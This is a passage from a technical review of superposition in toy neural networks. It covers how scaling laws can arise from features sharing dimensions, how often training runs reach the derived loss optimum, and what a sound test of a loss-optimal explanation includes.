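The random network has twice the naive loss, the same as a network that always outputs zero. Random codewords are enough to bring the loss within a factor of two of the trained network's. In the best designed code, every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, and the designers swapped connections to reduce the overlaps. This code does slightly better than the trained codewords when both use only three numbers, so the particular codewords that training found don't seem to be special.

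This evidence for a mechanism is much stronger than the original comparison with a baseline, because it includes a working reconstruction and a prediction about an intervention. But it covers only one small task. In a larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again nearly even, with a ratio of 0.06, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether the weights formed the same kind of code.

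Similar codes appear in other work. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) describes a small trained ReLU network that also gives each item a sparse binary code, though it identifies which items are active rather than computing a function of their values. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a theoretical construction of a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features, with every output accurate to within a stated error ε. Limiting the worst error is closer to using a loss with a very high exponent than to using squared error, so it makes sense that a similar code appeared once the exponent was raised. The theoretical guarantee does not apply to the trained network, which computes a different function.

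Nobody has yet derived the best weights for the fourth-power loss, so the code does not have a full loss-optimal explanation. The two-feature calculation explains why features should share neurons, but not why each feature should use 5 to 7 of them. The best reconstruction in the table still has a loss 12 per cent above the trained network's, and part of the gap comes from variation among the large input weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of that variation. But weights fitted freely to a designed code, in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, varied almost as much, and the researchers do not know why.

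## Scaling laws derived from how features share dimensions

In autoencoders with thousands of identical features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m once the network was wide enough to represent every feature. Language models show a similar regularity, known as a *neural scaling law*. As developers increase the number of parameters N, the loss falls approximately as

L = C/N^β + L₀

where L₀ is the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A 2024 reanalysis of Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, put β at about 0.35. Doubling N then removes about a fifth of the reducible loss.

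The toy models suggest that a scaling law could arise because the remaining loss comes either from features that the network leaves out or from interference among features that share dimensions.

### Leaving out the rare features

Suppose that features differ in frequency, and that the i-th most frequent one is active with probability pᵢ proportional to i^(−α). If a network stores the m most frequent features perfectly and drops the rest, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features:

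Σᵢ>ₘ i^(−α) ≈ [m^(−(α−1)) − n^(−(α−1))] / (α − 1)

When α is above 1 and n is much larger than m, the second term is negligible and the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.5, doubling m multiplies the loss by 0.71, so halving the loss takes four times as many dimensions. At α = 1.2, it takes 32 times as many. At α = 1, the sum is about ln(n/m), which is not a power law.

The second term can matter in small experiments. With 1,000 features and α = 1.5, the sum falls with an average exponent of 0.61 between m = 10 and m = 100, although the limiting exponent is 0.5.

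A linear autoencoder with equal feature importances minimizes its loss by storing the m features with the largest variance and dropping the others. This is a complete loss-optimal explanation of the network.

In several earlier theories, the exponent of the loss also depends on how steeply item or skill frequencies fall. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied how error falls with the amount of data for a learner that memorises items whose frequencies follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks acquire discrete skills in order of how often they are useful. Cabannes and colleagues analysed associative memories, which store pairs of items in a matrix of limited size.

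### Letting the features overlap

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, examines such laws under superposition. It uses the ReLU autoencoder with equal importances. Active features take values between 0 and 2, and in most experiments one feature is active on average. The largest networks had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 hidden dimensions. A second set of networks, with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions, covered 17 values of α from 0 to 2.

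The experimenters controlled the amount of superposition through the optimizer. Under ordinary weight decay, the columns of rare features tend to vanish. To produce strong superposition, they replaced weight decay with a step that lengthens columns shorter than 1 and shortens longer ones.

With ordinary weight decay, the networks stored roughly the m most frequent features. Their loss closely matched 4/3 (the average square of an active value) times the total frequency of the unrepresented features. The fitted exponents were close to α − 1 in the settings closest to the ideal of m perfectly stored features. The loss did not follow a power law when the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank.

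With the modified step, every feature kept a column of length near 1, and the loss was lower at the same width. The loss also fell with width at nearly the same rate for all three frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly falling frequencies.

The proposed geometric explanation is that the loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlaps between feature directions, which average about 1/m when many more than m directions spread out evenly in m dimensions. A suitable bias changes the size of the loss but, by this argument, not how it scales with m.

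The pattern changed when the frequencies were steep. The fitted exponents roughly followed

max{1, 2(α − 1)}

so they stayed near 1 up to α = 1.5 and then rose. Liu, Liu and Gore explain the second expression by dividing the features into two groups. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have the same angle to one another while reaching the smallest possible overlap, and in the trained networks about m²/2 columns were longer than 1. If the features beyond that number overlap heavily, their contribution to the loss is proportional to their total frequency, which falls as (m²)^(−(α−1)).

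At α = 1.5, both expressions give an exponent of 1. Doubling m therefore halves the loss under strong superposition, while in a network that drops rare features the loss falls only to 71 per cent of its original value.

The explanation of the steep case is only a sketch. There can be more than m²/2 near-perpendicular directions, because that limit applies only to sets with exactly equal angles. The researchers also trained wider networks in which m²/2 exceeded the number of features, so every feature could in principle have had small overlaps. For α above 1.5, the exponent still rose above 1, though it stayed below 2(α − 1). They present the formula as an observation and acknowledge that they did not solve for the best weights.

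### What the true optimum would predict

The two regimes cannot both be optimal, since they have different losses on the same data at the same width. The networks that dropped rare features do not minimise the reconstruction loss. The others may not minimise it either, because their optimizer was also adjusting the column lengths.

The modified step is equivalent to adding gradient descent on (|Wᵢ| − 1)² to the descent on the reconstruction loss. Training can then settle where the two updates cancel, which need not be a critical point of the reconstruction loss. In the trained networks, column lengths clustered on both sides of 1, usually above for frequent features and below for rare ones, so the added term was still affecting the weights. The main scan used ten weight decay settings evenly spaced from −1 to 1, which excludes zero, the only setting that would have trained on the reconstruction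 loss alone.

Guo and colleagues tested that missing case, using the same distribution of active values and an ordinary optimizer without weight decay. Their loss also fell as 1/m above the critical width. Their formula gives a critical width of about 9 for 10,240 equally frequent features with one active on average, although the formula assumes more active features. Nearly all the widths that Liu, Liu and Gore tested are larger than this. So the 1/m law probably does not depend on the modified step when feature frequencies are fairly even. In networks narrower than the critical width, a step that keeps every column near length 1 would force the network to represent features that it should drop.

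The rule of storing exactly m features fails as an optimum for almost any sparse data. By the same comparison as in the two-feature network, storing feature m + 1 in an antipodal pair with feature m is better than dropping it whenever

pₘ + ¾pₘ₊₁ < 1

In a long list of rare features, this is practically always true.

The theory of Guo and colleagues covers frequency exponents only up to about 1, and nobody has derived the best weights for steeper frequencies. But the loss of any explicit arrangement is an upper limit on the minimum loss, and a simple arrangement already improves on the fitted formula.

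Give each of the m/2 most frequent features its own dimension, and store all the others along nearly perpendicular directions in the remaining m/2 dimensions. The network recovers the first group exactly. The second group is active on a fraction of inputs proportional to m^(−(α−1)). When one of its features is active, the overlaps are of order 1/√m, and the negative bias needed to remove the interference adds a squared error of order (log n)/m, as in the Persian rug analysis. Multiplying the two factors gives a loss of order

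m^(−α) log n

This calculation is rough and requires m to be well above log n. The minimum loss cannot exceed the loss of this arrangement, so over a wide enough range of widths it must fall at least as fast as m^(−α), apart from the logarithm. For α between 1 and 2, that is steeper than a power law with exponent max{1, 2(α − 1)}. At α = 1.5, doubling m would leave about 35 per cent of the loss, instead of the 50 per cent implied by that exponent.

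Even in small networks, the divided arrangement has a lower loss than dropping features. With 1,000 features, 100 dimensions, α = 1.5 and one active feature on average, its loss is about 0.02 under a normal approximation to the interference, compared with 0.07 for dropping every feature after the hundredth.

The improvement comes from giving frequent features more of the space, in line with the rule of equal marginal returns. This is compatible with the modified step because all the columns can still have length 1. If the fitted exponent of 1 at α = 1.5 persisted in much larger networks, they would fall further behind the optimum as width increased. The tested widths, from 10 to 100, cover too narrow a range to show whether it persists.

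### Evidence from language models

Liu, Liu and Gore compared their toy model with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. The last layer of a language model holds one vector per token, and the dot product of that vector with the hidden state gives the token's score. These models have tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions.

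None of these vectors had a length near zero, so the models represent all their tokens in superposition. The average squared overlap between the normalized vectors fell roughly as 1/m, with considerable scatter. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts an exponent of 1 under strong superposition.

Language models train on cross-entropy rather than squared error, so the researchers expanded the cross-entropy for small overlaps, assuming a hidden state that points exactly along the correct token's vector. The first term that depends on width is proportional to the squared overlaps, so it also falls as 1/m. They also assumed that the lengths of the token vectors don't depend on width, which the measurements roughly supported.

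They then evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted the losses with

L = C/m^a + L₀

The fit used the same C and a for all models but allowed a different L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla models give a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06, calculated from their exponent of 0.35 for the parameter count N, which grows as m^2.52.

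These results count against the simple account in which tokens are the relevant features and models drop the rare ones. In the fitted law, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions reduces the width-dependent part of the loss by 47 per cent. Under the simple account, with 50,000 tokens and α = 1, the same change would reduce the loss by only 18 per cent.

These measurements are much weaker evidence that interference causes the loss. The dropped-feature formula also gives an exponent of 0.91 when α = 1.91. Token frequencies rule out this explanation only if tokens are the features that matter, and the frequencies of more abstract features need to be measured separately, for instance with sparse autoencoders. The overlaps are weak evidence too, because random vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the output layer of an untrained model would pass the same test.

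Wider models also usually have more layers. If depth grows in proportion to width, a loss that falls as one over depth is indistinguishable from one that falls as one over width. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that processing in the layers must contribute to the loss, and suggest that its contribution is of similar size.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that power laws also fit the losses of networks trained on a simpler task, predicting the next step of various random walks. The fits are nearly as good as those for natural language, and sometimes better. A good fit therefore gives little evidence about which mechanism produces a power law.

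Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output layer but do not show what drives the loss elsewhere in the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. Guo and colleagues cite a result of roughly this kind by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who studied small language models that learn to imitate a larger one. They found that the loss stops falling at a floor when the small model is narrower than a critical width, and they attribute the floor to dropped features. The critical width follows the same formula as in the autoencoders, up to a constant.

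### Power laws in training time

Loss also falls as a power of training time, and the explanations for this concern how the network changes during training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to multiply the i-th feature by a fixed coefficient proportional to i^(−c). The feature's frequency was proportional to i^(−α).

Without superposition, the training equations have an exact solution. The network learns each coefficient independently, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. By time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/α) features, and the rest still contribute their full error. Adding up that error gives a loss that falls as

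t^(−(α + 2c − 1)/α)

This argument is the same as the one for dropped features, except that the missing features are ones the network has not learned yet. The optimal weights have zero error here, so analyzing the optimum would not reveal the power law.

The researchers then compressed the 1,024 features through a random projection to between 128 and 512 dimensions. In the middle of training, the exponent was about 1 for every combination of α and c they tried. The formula for the uncompressed network gives an exponent of only 0.09 when α = 1.1 and c = 0. They suggest the projection mixes frequent and rare features, so that the network learns them all in parallel. Later in training, the loss leveled off at a value that depended on the width.

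Chen and colleagues measured this second exponent but could not derive it. The networks they compared also differ in more than their number of dimensions, since only the compressed one has a ReLU and a bias. The exponent of 1 did not appear in their analysis of compressed networks without these. The projection is random and fixed, so the experiment shows how superposition affects learning but not whether training would produce it.

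### Fixed exponents and the shape of a model

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine width and training time with a third factor, the number of layers ℓ. They propose that the loss of current language models has the form

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rate over all steps. Their hypothesis is that data and architecture change the coefficients but usually not the exponents.

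| Part of the loss | Proposed cause | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, τ^(−1/3) | Gradients shrink as softmax outputs become sharply peaked | Dynamics of training |
| Width, 1/m | Interference among overlapping features | Geometry, without a derived optimum |
| Depth, 1/ℓ | Many layers make similar corrections, and their errors average out | Toy residual network and measurements |

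None of the three exponents comes from finding the weights with the lowest loss. The paper does use an optimality argument for a different choice, the shape of the model. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the width and depth terms have the smallest sum when

m/ℓ = c₂/(2c₃)

The width term is then twice the depth term, and both fall as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.35 estimated for Chinchilla. The fitted coefficients give a best width-to-depth ratio of about 64 for Chinchilla, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 keeps the reducible loss less than 5 per cent above its minimum.

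With the exponents fixed in advance, the formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. When the researchers let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker. Liu and Gore say this of the Pythia models, which span a limited range of sizes. In another family, Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so its losses cannot be used to separate the two terms. According to the formula, depth accounts for a third of the size-dependent loss in a model of the best shape, so the earlier exponent of 0.91 cannot be evidence about superposition alone.

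Liu and Gore also discuss the older view that power laws in the data determine the scaling exponents. A prediction based on language statistics puts the exponent for dataset size between 0.14 and 0.19, which agrees with the early part of training. They suggest that both views may be right, each for a different stage of training.

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's gradients to study the choice between width and depth. It defines a single number, F, that combines how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in each input coordinate with how much the responses to different coordinates overlap. For a linear regression that fits noisy data, the paper proves that the same noise term raises both F and the prediction error.

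They trained small language models in 152 shapes, across 12 parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. Among the best shapes for each budget, F and the loss had a correlation of 0.97. Within single budgets, the correlation was at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upward, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million. This is an association in trained networks, supported by a proof for a much simpler model. A low F also doesn't always mean that a network has learned successfully. A toy autoencoder trained on 40,000 examples had a low F but did no better than a network that always outputs the average training example, and such a network has an F of zero.

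The two studies of shape also disagree about how depth should grow. Liu and Gore's constant ratio of width to depth implies that the best depth grows as N^(1/3), whereas Sun and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.46. Their models are far smaller than those Liu and Gore's formula should apply to. Also, near a flat minimum, small differences in loss can shift the apparent best shape considerably.

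## Whether training reaches the derived optimum

A derived optimum explains a trained network only if training ends at or near it. Some attention layers trained on very simple tasks did not reach their derived optimum, and neither do about half of all runs of the bias-free two-feature network when features are rare. In experiments with other toy networks, some runs stop too early, some get stuck, and some reach or nearly reach the lowest loss with a structure that the loss does not explain.

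### Runs that stop too early

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the phase-diagram experiments of Elhage and colleagues, including a control with 20 features and 20 dimensions. In this control, each feature can have its own dimension at zero loss, so no features should share a dimension at any sparsity. After 1,500 training steps, however, about 8 per cent of the features seemed to be in superposition at S = 0.95, and about 82 per cent at S = 0.99. Bal trained these networks again for 8,000 steps. In all three runs at each setting, every feature then had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

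According to Bal, this happens because a rare feature appears in few training batches, so training adjusts its weights slowly. Storing two features as an antipodal pair also adds only p²/3 to the loss. At S = 0.99 this is about 0.00003, a hundredth of the loss from leaving a feature out. The gradient therefore pushes strongly towards storing each feature but only weakly towards separating two that already share a dimension. In a network with fewer dimensions than features, superposition caused by incomplete training would be hard to spot, because the theory also predicts more superposition at high sparsity. Researchers can rule this out by training for longer, as Guo and colleagues did with their large autoencoders.

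The measure of sharing can also mislead. The original definition of dimensionality scales Wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator, but Bal's formula does not. As a result, a dropped feature with a tiny column can score 1, as if it had its own dimension. Bal gives an example of this, but checks the column's length only for features that score below 0.1. This probably explains why, in the case with 20 dimensions and features that are never zero, the published table counts all 160 features as dedicated, even though their capacities cannot add up to more than 20. The problem does not affect the control result, because a network can reach zero loss only by recovering all 20 features.

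### Runs that get stuck

Training for longer does not help a run that has converged to a suboptimal solution. Neubauer and Assis trained autoencoders with six features and two hidden dimensions for 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The features were either 0 or 1, and at least one was always active. If exactly one is active, the network has zero loss when its weight columns form a regular hexagon, each column has length √2, and every bias is −1. The active feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1, its two neighbours' outputs are 2 × ½ − 1 = 0, and the ReLU sets the other three outputs to 0. An earlier classification of this network's solutions left out the hexagon because it lies exactly where a ReLU switches on, and the classification method did not apply there.

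At each of ten sparsities from 0.426 to 1, Neubauer and Assis started 200 runs from this hexagon and 200 from a square with random noise added. Hexagons had the lowest loss at every sparsity from 0.964 upwards, but runs that started from noisy squares rarely reached them. Many of those runs ended with one or more *dead* features, which have a tiny column and a strongly negative bias. The ReLU keeps a dead feature's output at zero, so small changes to the feature's weights do not reduce its error, and training rarely revives it. Dead features seemed to be the main reason these runs had a higher average loss.

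A few extra runs suggested that a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.005 would have produced more hexagons. The step size does not affect which weights are optimal, so the optimum alone cannot explain how often hexagons appear.

Starting from the hexagon did not guarantee a low loss on denser data. At S = 0.426, some of these runs ended with a loss of about 0.15 and others with about 0.25. At S = 0.892, pentagons and four-sided shapes both reached low losses, and the loss varied more within each shape than between the two, so it gives little reason to expect one shape over the other. Neubauer and Assis did not derive the minimum for these denser settings, so the runs are compared only with the lowest loss that any run reached.

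A larger set of runs comes from *recurrent* networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) trains them to repeat each input k steps later. The network must hold k + 1 inputs at once, in most experiments with only two hidden dimensions, and an input's direction in the hidden state changes as it ages. If the output passes through a ReLU, an input with a negative overlap with the readout direction adds nothing to the output. When inputs are sparse, the best arrangement therefore keeps each input's overlap negative until the input is due, then makes it positive.

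Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each of three kinds at 12 combinations of delay and sparsity, then counted how many had roughly the geometry their analysis predicts.

| Network | Geometry counted as a success | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear throughout | Inputs shrink with age and turn by less than 180° before they are due | 11–31% |
| Linear memory, ReLU output | Inputs shrink with age and turn by more than 180° before they are due | 21–54% |
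| ReLU in memory and output | Only the input that is due has a clearly positive overlap with the readout | 8–31% |

These tests check shape only roughly and do not compare each network's loss with the minimum, so a network could pass with a mediocre loss. Some networks may have failed because training ended too soon, since it usually lasted only 1,000 batches. For linear networks with long delays, many runs settled on oscillating solutions that were better than a trivial baseline but not optimal.

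Each of the paper's main illustrations of geometry shows the network with the lowest loss out of 100, and its phase-transition results are averages over the best 50 of 1,000 networks at each sparsity. At the lowest success rate in the table, 8.2 per cent, 100 runs will almost certainly include a success, but ten runs will include one only about 57 per cent of the time. The illustrations are therefore good evidence about the optimum, but most individual runs at these settings looked different.

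Training also failed in higher dimensions. In an experiment with 100 hidden dimensions, 75 features and a delay of two steps, all 1,000 networks put the waiting inputs mostly on the negative side. In some, the input that was due was also on the negative side, so the ReLU deleted the answer. Sharma and colleagues suspected that this happened because an output held at zero passes back no gradient, the same problem that produces dead features. When they retrained the networks with a *leaky* ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through, none failed this way. This supports their diagnosis, although a leaky ReLU also changes the optimum, because negative overlaps now cause some error.

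### Different structures with nearly the same loss

In the examples so far, a run that missed the optimum usually had a visibly higher loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes a task in which a run can miss the optimum with almost no increase in loss. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the features. On average, eight features were active at once.

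Networks trained with different learning rates reached practically the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one *monosemantic* neuron each, one that responds only to that feature. Five had two such neurons, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers could not work out what algorithm those networks used.

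The monosemantic neurons all had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to steer training towards such neurons by starting the biases near −1. A neuron's typical input at the start is about 1/8, so at first no neuron responds and the gradient is zero. A decay term slowly moves the biases towards zero until some neurons begin to respond, and training then proceeds as usual. Networks initialized this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate. The method stopped working when the initial bias was above about −1/8.

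The researchers switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks were minimising the same loss as before and only the path training took had changed. A penalty on neuron activity produced about as many monosemantic neurons, but it changes the loss, so a derivation of the optimum would have to include the penalty.

The monosemantic solution's effect on the loss depends on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, the negative start made no visible difference to the loss. With 256 to 512 neurons it made the loss slightly worse, and with more than 512 slightly better. The larger drawback is the computation required, because giving each feature its own neuron takes at least 512 neurons for an input of 64 numbers. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing some of the connections, but removing even a modest share raised the loss significantly.

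Nobody has derived the minimum loss for this task. If the two kinds of solution tie, the loss cannot explain why training reaches one rather than the other. If the monosemantic one is slightly better, as the results for wide networks suggest, then training at a low learning rate reaches a loss only slightly above the minimum but produces a completely different structure. Either way, a nearly minimal loss is not enough to determine what the neurons do. The tie, or near-tie, is also specific to this task. When the network had to compute absolute values of features, monosemantic networks had lower losses, but producing them reliably took a higher learning rate or a slower decay as well as a negative initial bias.

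Jermyn and colleagues tentatively believe that the solutions lie in separate basins of the loss. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, they would expect the neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off. In networks whose features differed in frequency, the number of monosemantic neurons did keep rising after that point. They attribute this to rare features, which take a long time to learn and barely affect the loss. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the structure has stopped changing.

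### Features that share a neuron by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that features can share neurons even when there are more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own. It named regularisation and noise in the neurons among the causes, whereas people often explain polysemantic neurons by a shortage of neurons. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives how often features share neurons for these other reasons in a small autoencoder.

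The network has at least as many hidden neurons as features, no biases, and a penalty λ on the absolute activity of its neurons. Every training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss is

Σᵢ [ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wₖᵢ| ]

where Wₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to neuron k. Ignoring interference and constant factors, the size of each nonzero weight grows at the rate

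(1 − |Wᵢ|²) |Wₖᵢ| − λ

Weights above λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As the column's length approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it, until only one is left. That weight is usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses its place on the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the overlap is negative and the ReLU removes it, so both features stay. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

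n²/4m

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. Trained networks between these two widths followed the formula closely. Accidental sharing becomes unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, here about 65,000.

These networks have reached an optimum. Since two features are never active together, storing them as an antipodal pair on one neuron gives exactly the same loss as giving each its own neuron. The loss therefore has many equally good minimisers, which differ in how many neurons are shared, and the random starting weights largely determine which one the network reaches. The third premise of a loss-optimal explanation fails here because the minimisers do not all have the structure being explained.

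If features could be active together, separate neurons would reconstruct them better. In a discussion of the report, one reader predicted that sharing would mostly disappear, given frequent enough overlaps and enough training. One of the researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, and expected the race between weights to dominate. The penalty on activity is another reason to expect existing pairs to survive. If one feature in a pair acquires a small weight ε on an empty neuron, the outputs change only in proportion to ε², while the penalty rises in proportion to ε, so training pushes the weight back to zero. Frequent overlaps could still prevent pairs from forming. In Bal's control, features that were sometimes active together eventually separated, but that network had no penalty on activity.

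### Codes that look optimal without training

It is also possible to credit training with a structure that needs no training at all. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined a common argument of this kind, which treats a set of feature directions as efficient if its interference is close to the theoretical minimum. For a linear readout that recovers each feature at full strength, the squared interference, averaged over pairs of features, is at least

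(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is the same limit that the Persian rug reaches. With the best linear readout, the ratio of a code's interference to the limit is

m/(n(n − m)) × (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − n)

Here hᵢ = WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ, where F = WWᵀ, is the upper limit on capacity from Ivanov and colleagues' proof. The hᵢ always add up to m, so the ratio is 1 exactly when they are all equal. The ratio therefore measures only how evenly the features spread over the available dimensions.

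Random directions spread very evenly, so they nearly reach the limit. A code that repeats the same m perpendicular directions several times reaches it exactly, with a ratio of 1, but is useless because no decoder can distinguish features that share a direction.

| Code | Ratio to the limit |
|---|---|
| Random directions, 7 codes | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Published decoder matrices, 40 codes | 1.0055–1.2018 |
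| Sparse autoencoders trained on a random model, 10 layers | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| Small networks trained with squared error | 18.6–32.3 |
| Small networks trained with fourth-power error | 1.0002 |

Of the 40 published matrices, 24 come from *sparse autoencoders*, which break a language model's activity into a large set of directions. The other 16 are weight matrices from a language model. All 40 were further from the limit than the same number of random directions in the same dimension. To test whether fitting a sparse autoencoder causes this, Borobia and colleagues compared published autoencoders for a small language model with others trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy. In all ten layers, the autoencoder for the random copy was closer to the limit. The extra interference therefore seems to come from what the language model learned, though the evidence is from a single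 pair of models.

In the small networks, comparing the ratio across the two losses gives better evidence than a single value. A ratio of 1.0002 is weak evidence by itself, because random directions do as well. But the researchers set the loss themselves, and the ratio differed by a factor of more than 18 between the two losses. They also measured how many features could be active together, in the worst case, before a linear rule with a threshold could no longer read some feature. Networks trained with fourth-power error did better than untrained codes on this test, but their advantage shrank from 42 to 18 per cent as width increased to 400.

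### What a sound test includes

To test a loss-optimal explanation, researchers should first find the lowest possible loss, or at least prove a lower bound on it, for the loss function and data used in training. They should then report how far above that value each run ended. This gap has to be small compared with the gap between the minimum and the lowest loss a network can reach without the predicted structure. In Jermyn and colleagues' decoding task, the second gap may be close to zero, in which case measuring the loss can't confirm the structure.

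The number of runs matters as much as their average. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time. Thirty successes in a row rule out a failure rate above 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A paper should report the share of all runs that have the structure, even if its figures show only the best runs. Some runs should continue well after the loss levels off, and the structure should be measured again at the end.

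The last requirement is an untrained control, in which researchers apply the same measurement to random weights of the same shape. Such controls have given surprising results in larger models too. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions could barely move from their random starting points. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests one reason why random networks can look structured. The input data may already be in superposition, and multiplying it by even a random weight matrix preserves that superposition.

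## Explanations that ask for less than the global minimum

A weaker form of an optimality argument can sometimes explain a trained network that does not reach the global minimum of its loss. The network may minimise a slightly different quantity, or its loss may be close enough to the minimum to determine its structure. A theory may also predict which of several critical points a learner tends toward at each stage.

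### Adding a term the derivation left out

Weight decay is the easiest correction to calculate. Suppose that a feature has a dimension to itself and a squared weight of u, so the network outputs u times the feature's value. In units where the feature's mean square is 1, its error adds I(1 − u)² to the loss. Weight decay of strength λ adds λu, and the total is

I(1 − u)² + λu

Setting the slope to zero gives

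u = 1 − λ/(2I)

The penalty therefore shrinks every feature, and it shrinks unimportant ones most. If I is below λ/2, the formula gives a negative u, which is impossible for a squared weight, so the minimum is at u = 0. The network then drops the feature even if an empty dimension is available for it.

For a linear network with 20 dimensions and 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, the optimum without a penalty is to store all 20 features perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the optimum is to store only nine, and the ninth has a squared weight of 0.13. Someone who compared this second network with the minimum of the unpenalised loss would conclude that training had failed, although it had found the exact minimum of the penalised loss.

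The penalty removes rare features first. A feature that is active with probability p, and uniform between 0 and 1 when active, has a mean square of p/3, so without a bias the condition for dropping it becomes Ip/3 < λ/2. At I = 1 and p = 0.01, a penalty of λ = 0.007 is enough. This fits the scaling experiments, in which ordinary weight decay removed the columns of rare features.

The calculation applies to plain gradient descent on the sum of the two terms. Some popular optimizers, such as AdamW, rescale the gradient of the loss but not the decay. Training with them settles where the two updates cancel, which is generally not a minimum of the sum.

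### Settling for a nearly minimal loss

Another option is to keep the original loss but claim less about where training ended. If every network below a certain loss has the structure, training only has to get below that loss.

How much this helps depends on the data. In the two-feature model with equal importances and p = 0.5, the antipodal pair has a loss of 0.083, and dropping one feature with the best bias has a loss of 0.104. A run that ends 25 per cent above the pair's loss could therefore have either structure. Dividing the two loss formulas gives the size of this margin at any p. As a fraction of the pair's loss, it is

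1/p − 7/4

The margin is zero at p = 4/7, where the two solutions have equal loss. At p = 0.1 it is 825 per cent, and at p = 0.01 the loss from dropping a feature is 99 times the pair's. Even a badly trained network can therefore pass the test when features are rare.

These figures compare two fixed solutions. Adjusting the pair's weights and biases lowers its loss at p = 0.5 to about 0.076, so the real margin is somewhat wider. But other networks lie between the two solutions. Weights of 1 and −0.9 without biases have a loss of 0.090, only 8 per cent above that of the original pair. A nearly minimal loss therefore explains the signs of the weights better than their sizes.

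Sometimes the losses of different solutions are too close to explain which one training finds. In the densest setting that Neubauer and Assis tried, with six features in two dimensions, two very different solutions both reached a loss slightly above 0.15. One was a hexagon with positive biases. The other gave one dimension to a single feature and squeezed the remaining five into the second dimension. Runs seemed to get stuck in this arrangement when one bias happened to start fairly large, so explaining why they ended there requires looking at the path of training.

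### Ranking critical points by complexity

Another property of a solution is how many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* to explain why a learner might prefer a solution with a higher loss.

They studied the ReLU autoencoder in the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active on each input. Every feature is equally likely to be the active one, and its value x is uniform between 0 and 1. In this limit the loss has an exact formula. Suppose that the active feature's column has a positive overlap g with another column, whose output has a bias b between −g and 0. The unwanted output is gx + b wherever that is positive, and its average square is

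(g + b)³ / (3g)

A similar expression gives the error in the active feature's own output, and adding up all the terms gives the loss of the whole network.

With two hidden dimensions and five to eight features, a regular polygon with one corner per feature is a critical point of this loss at suitable lengths and biases. A smaller polygon that leaves some features out is also a critical point. Above eight corners, a numerical search found such solutions only when the number of corners was a multiple of four.

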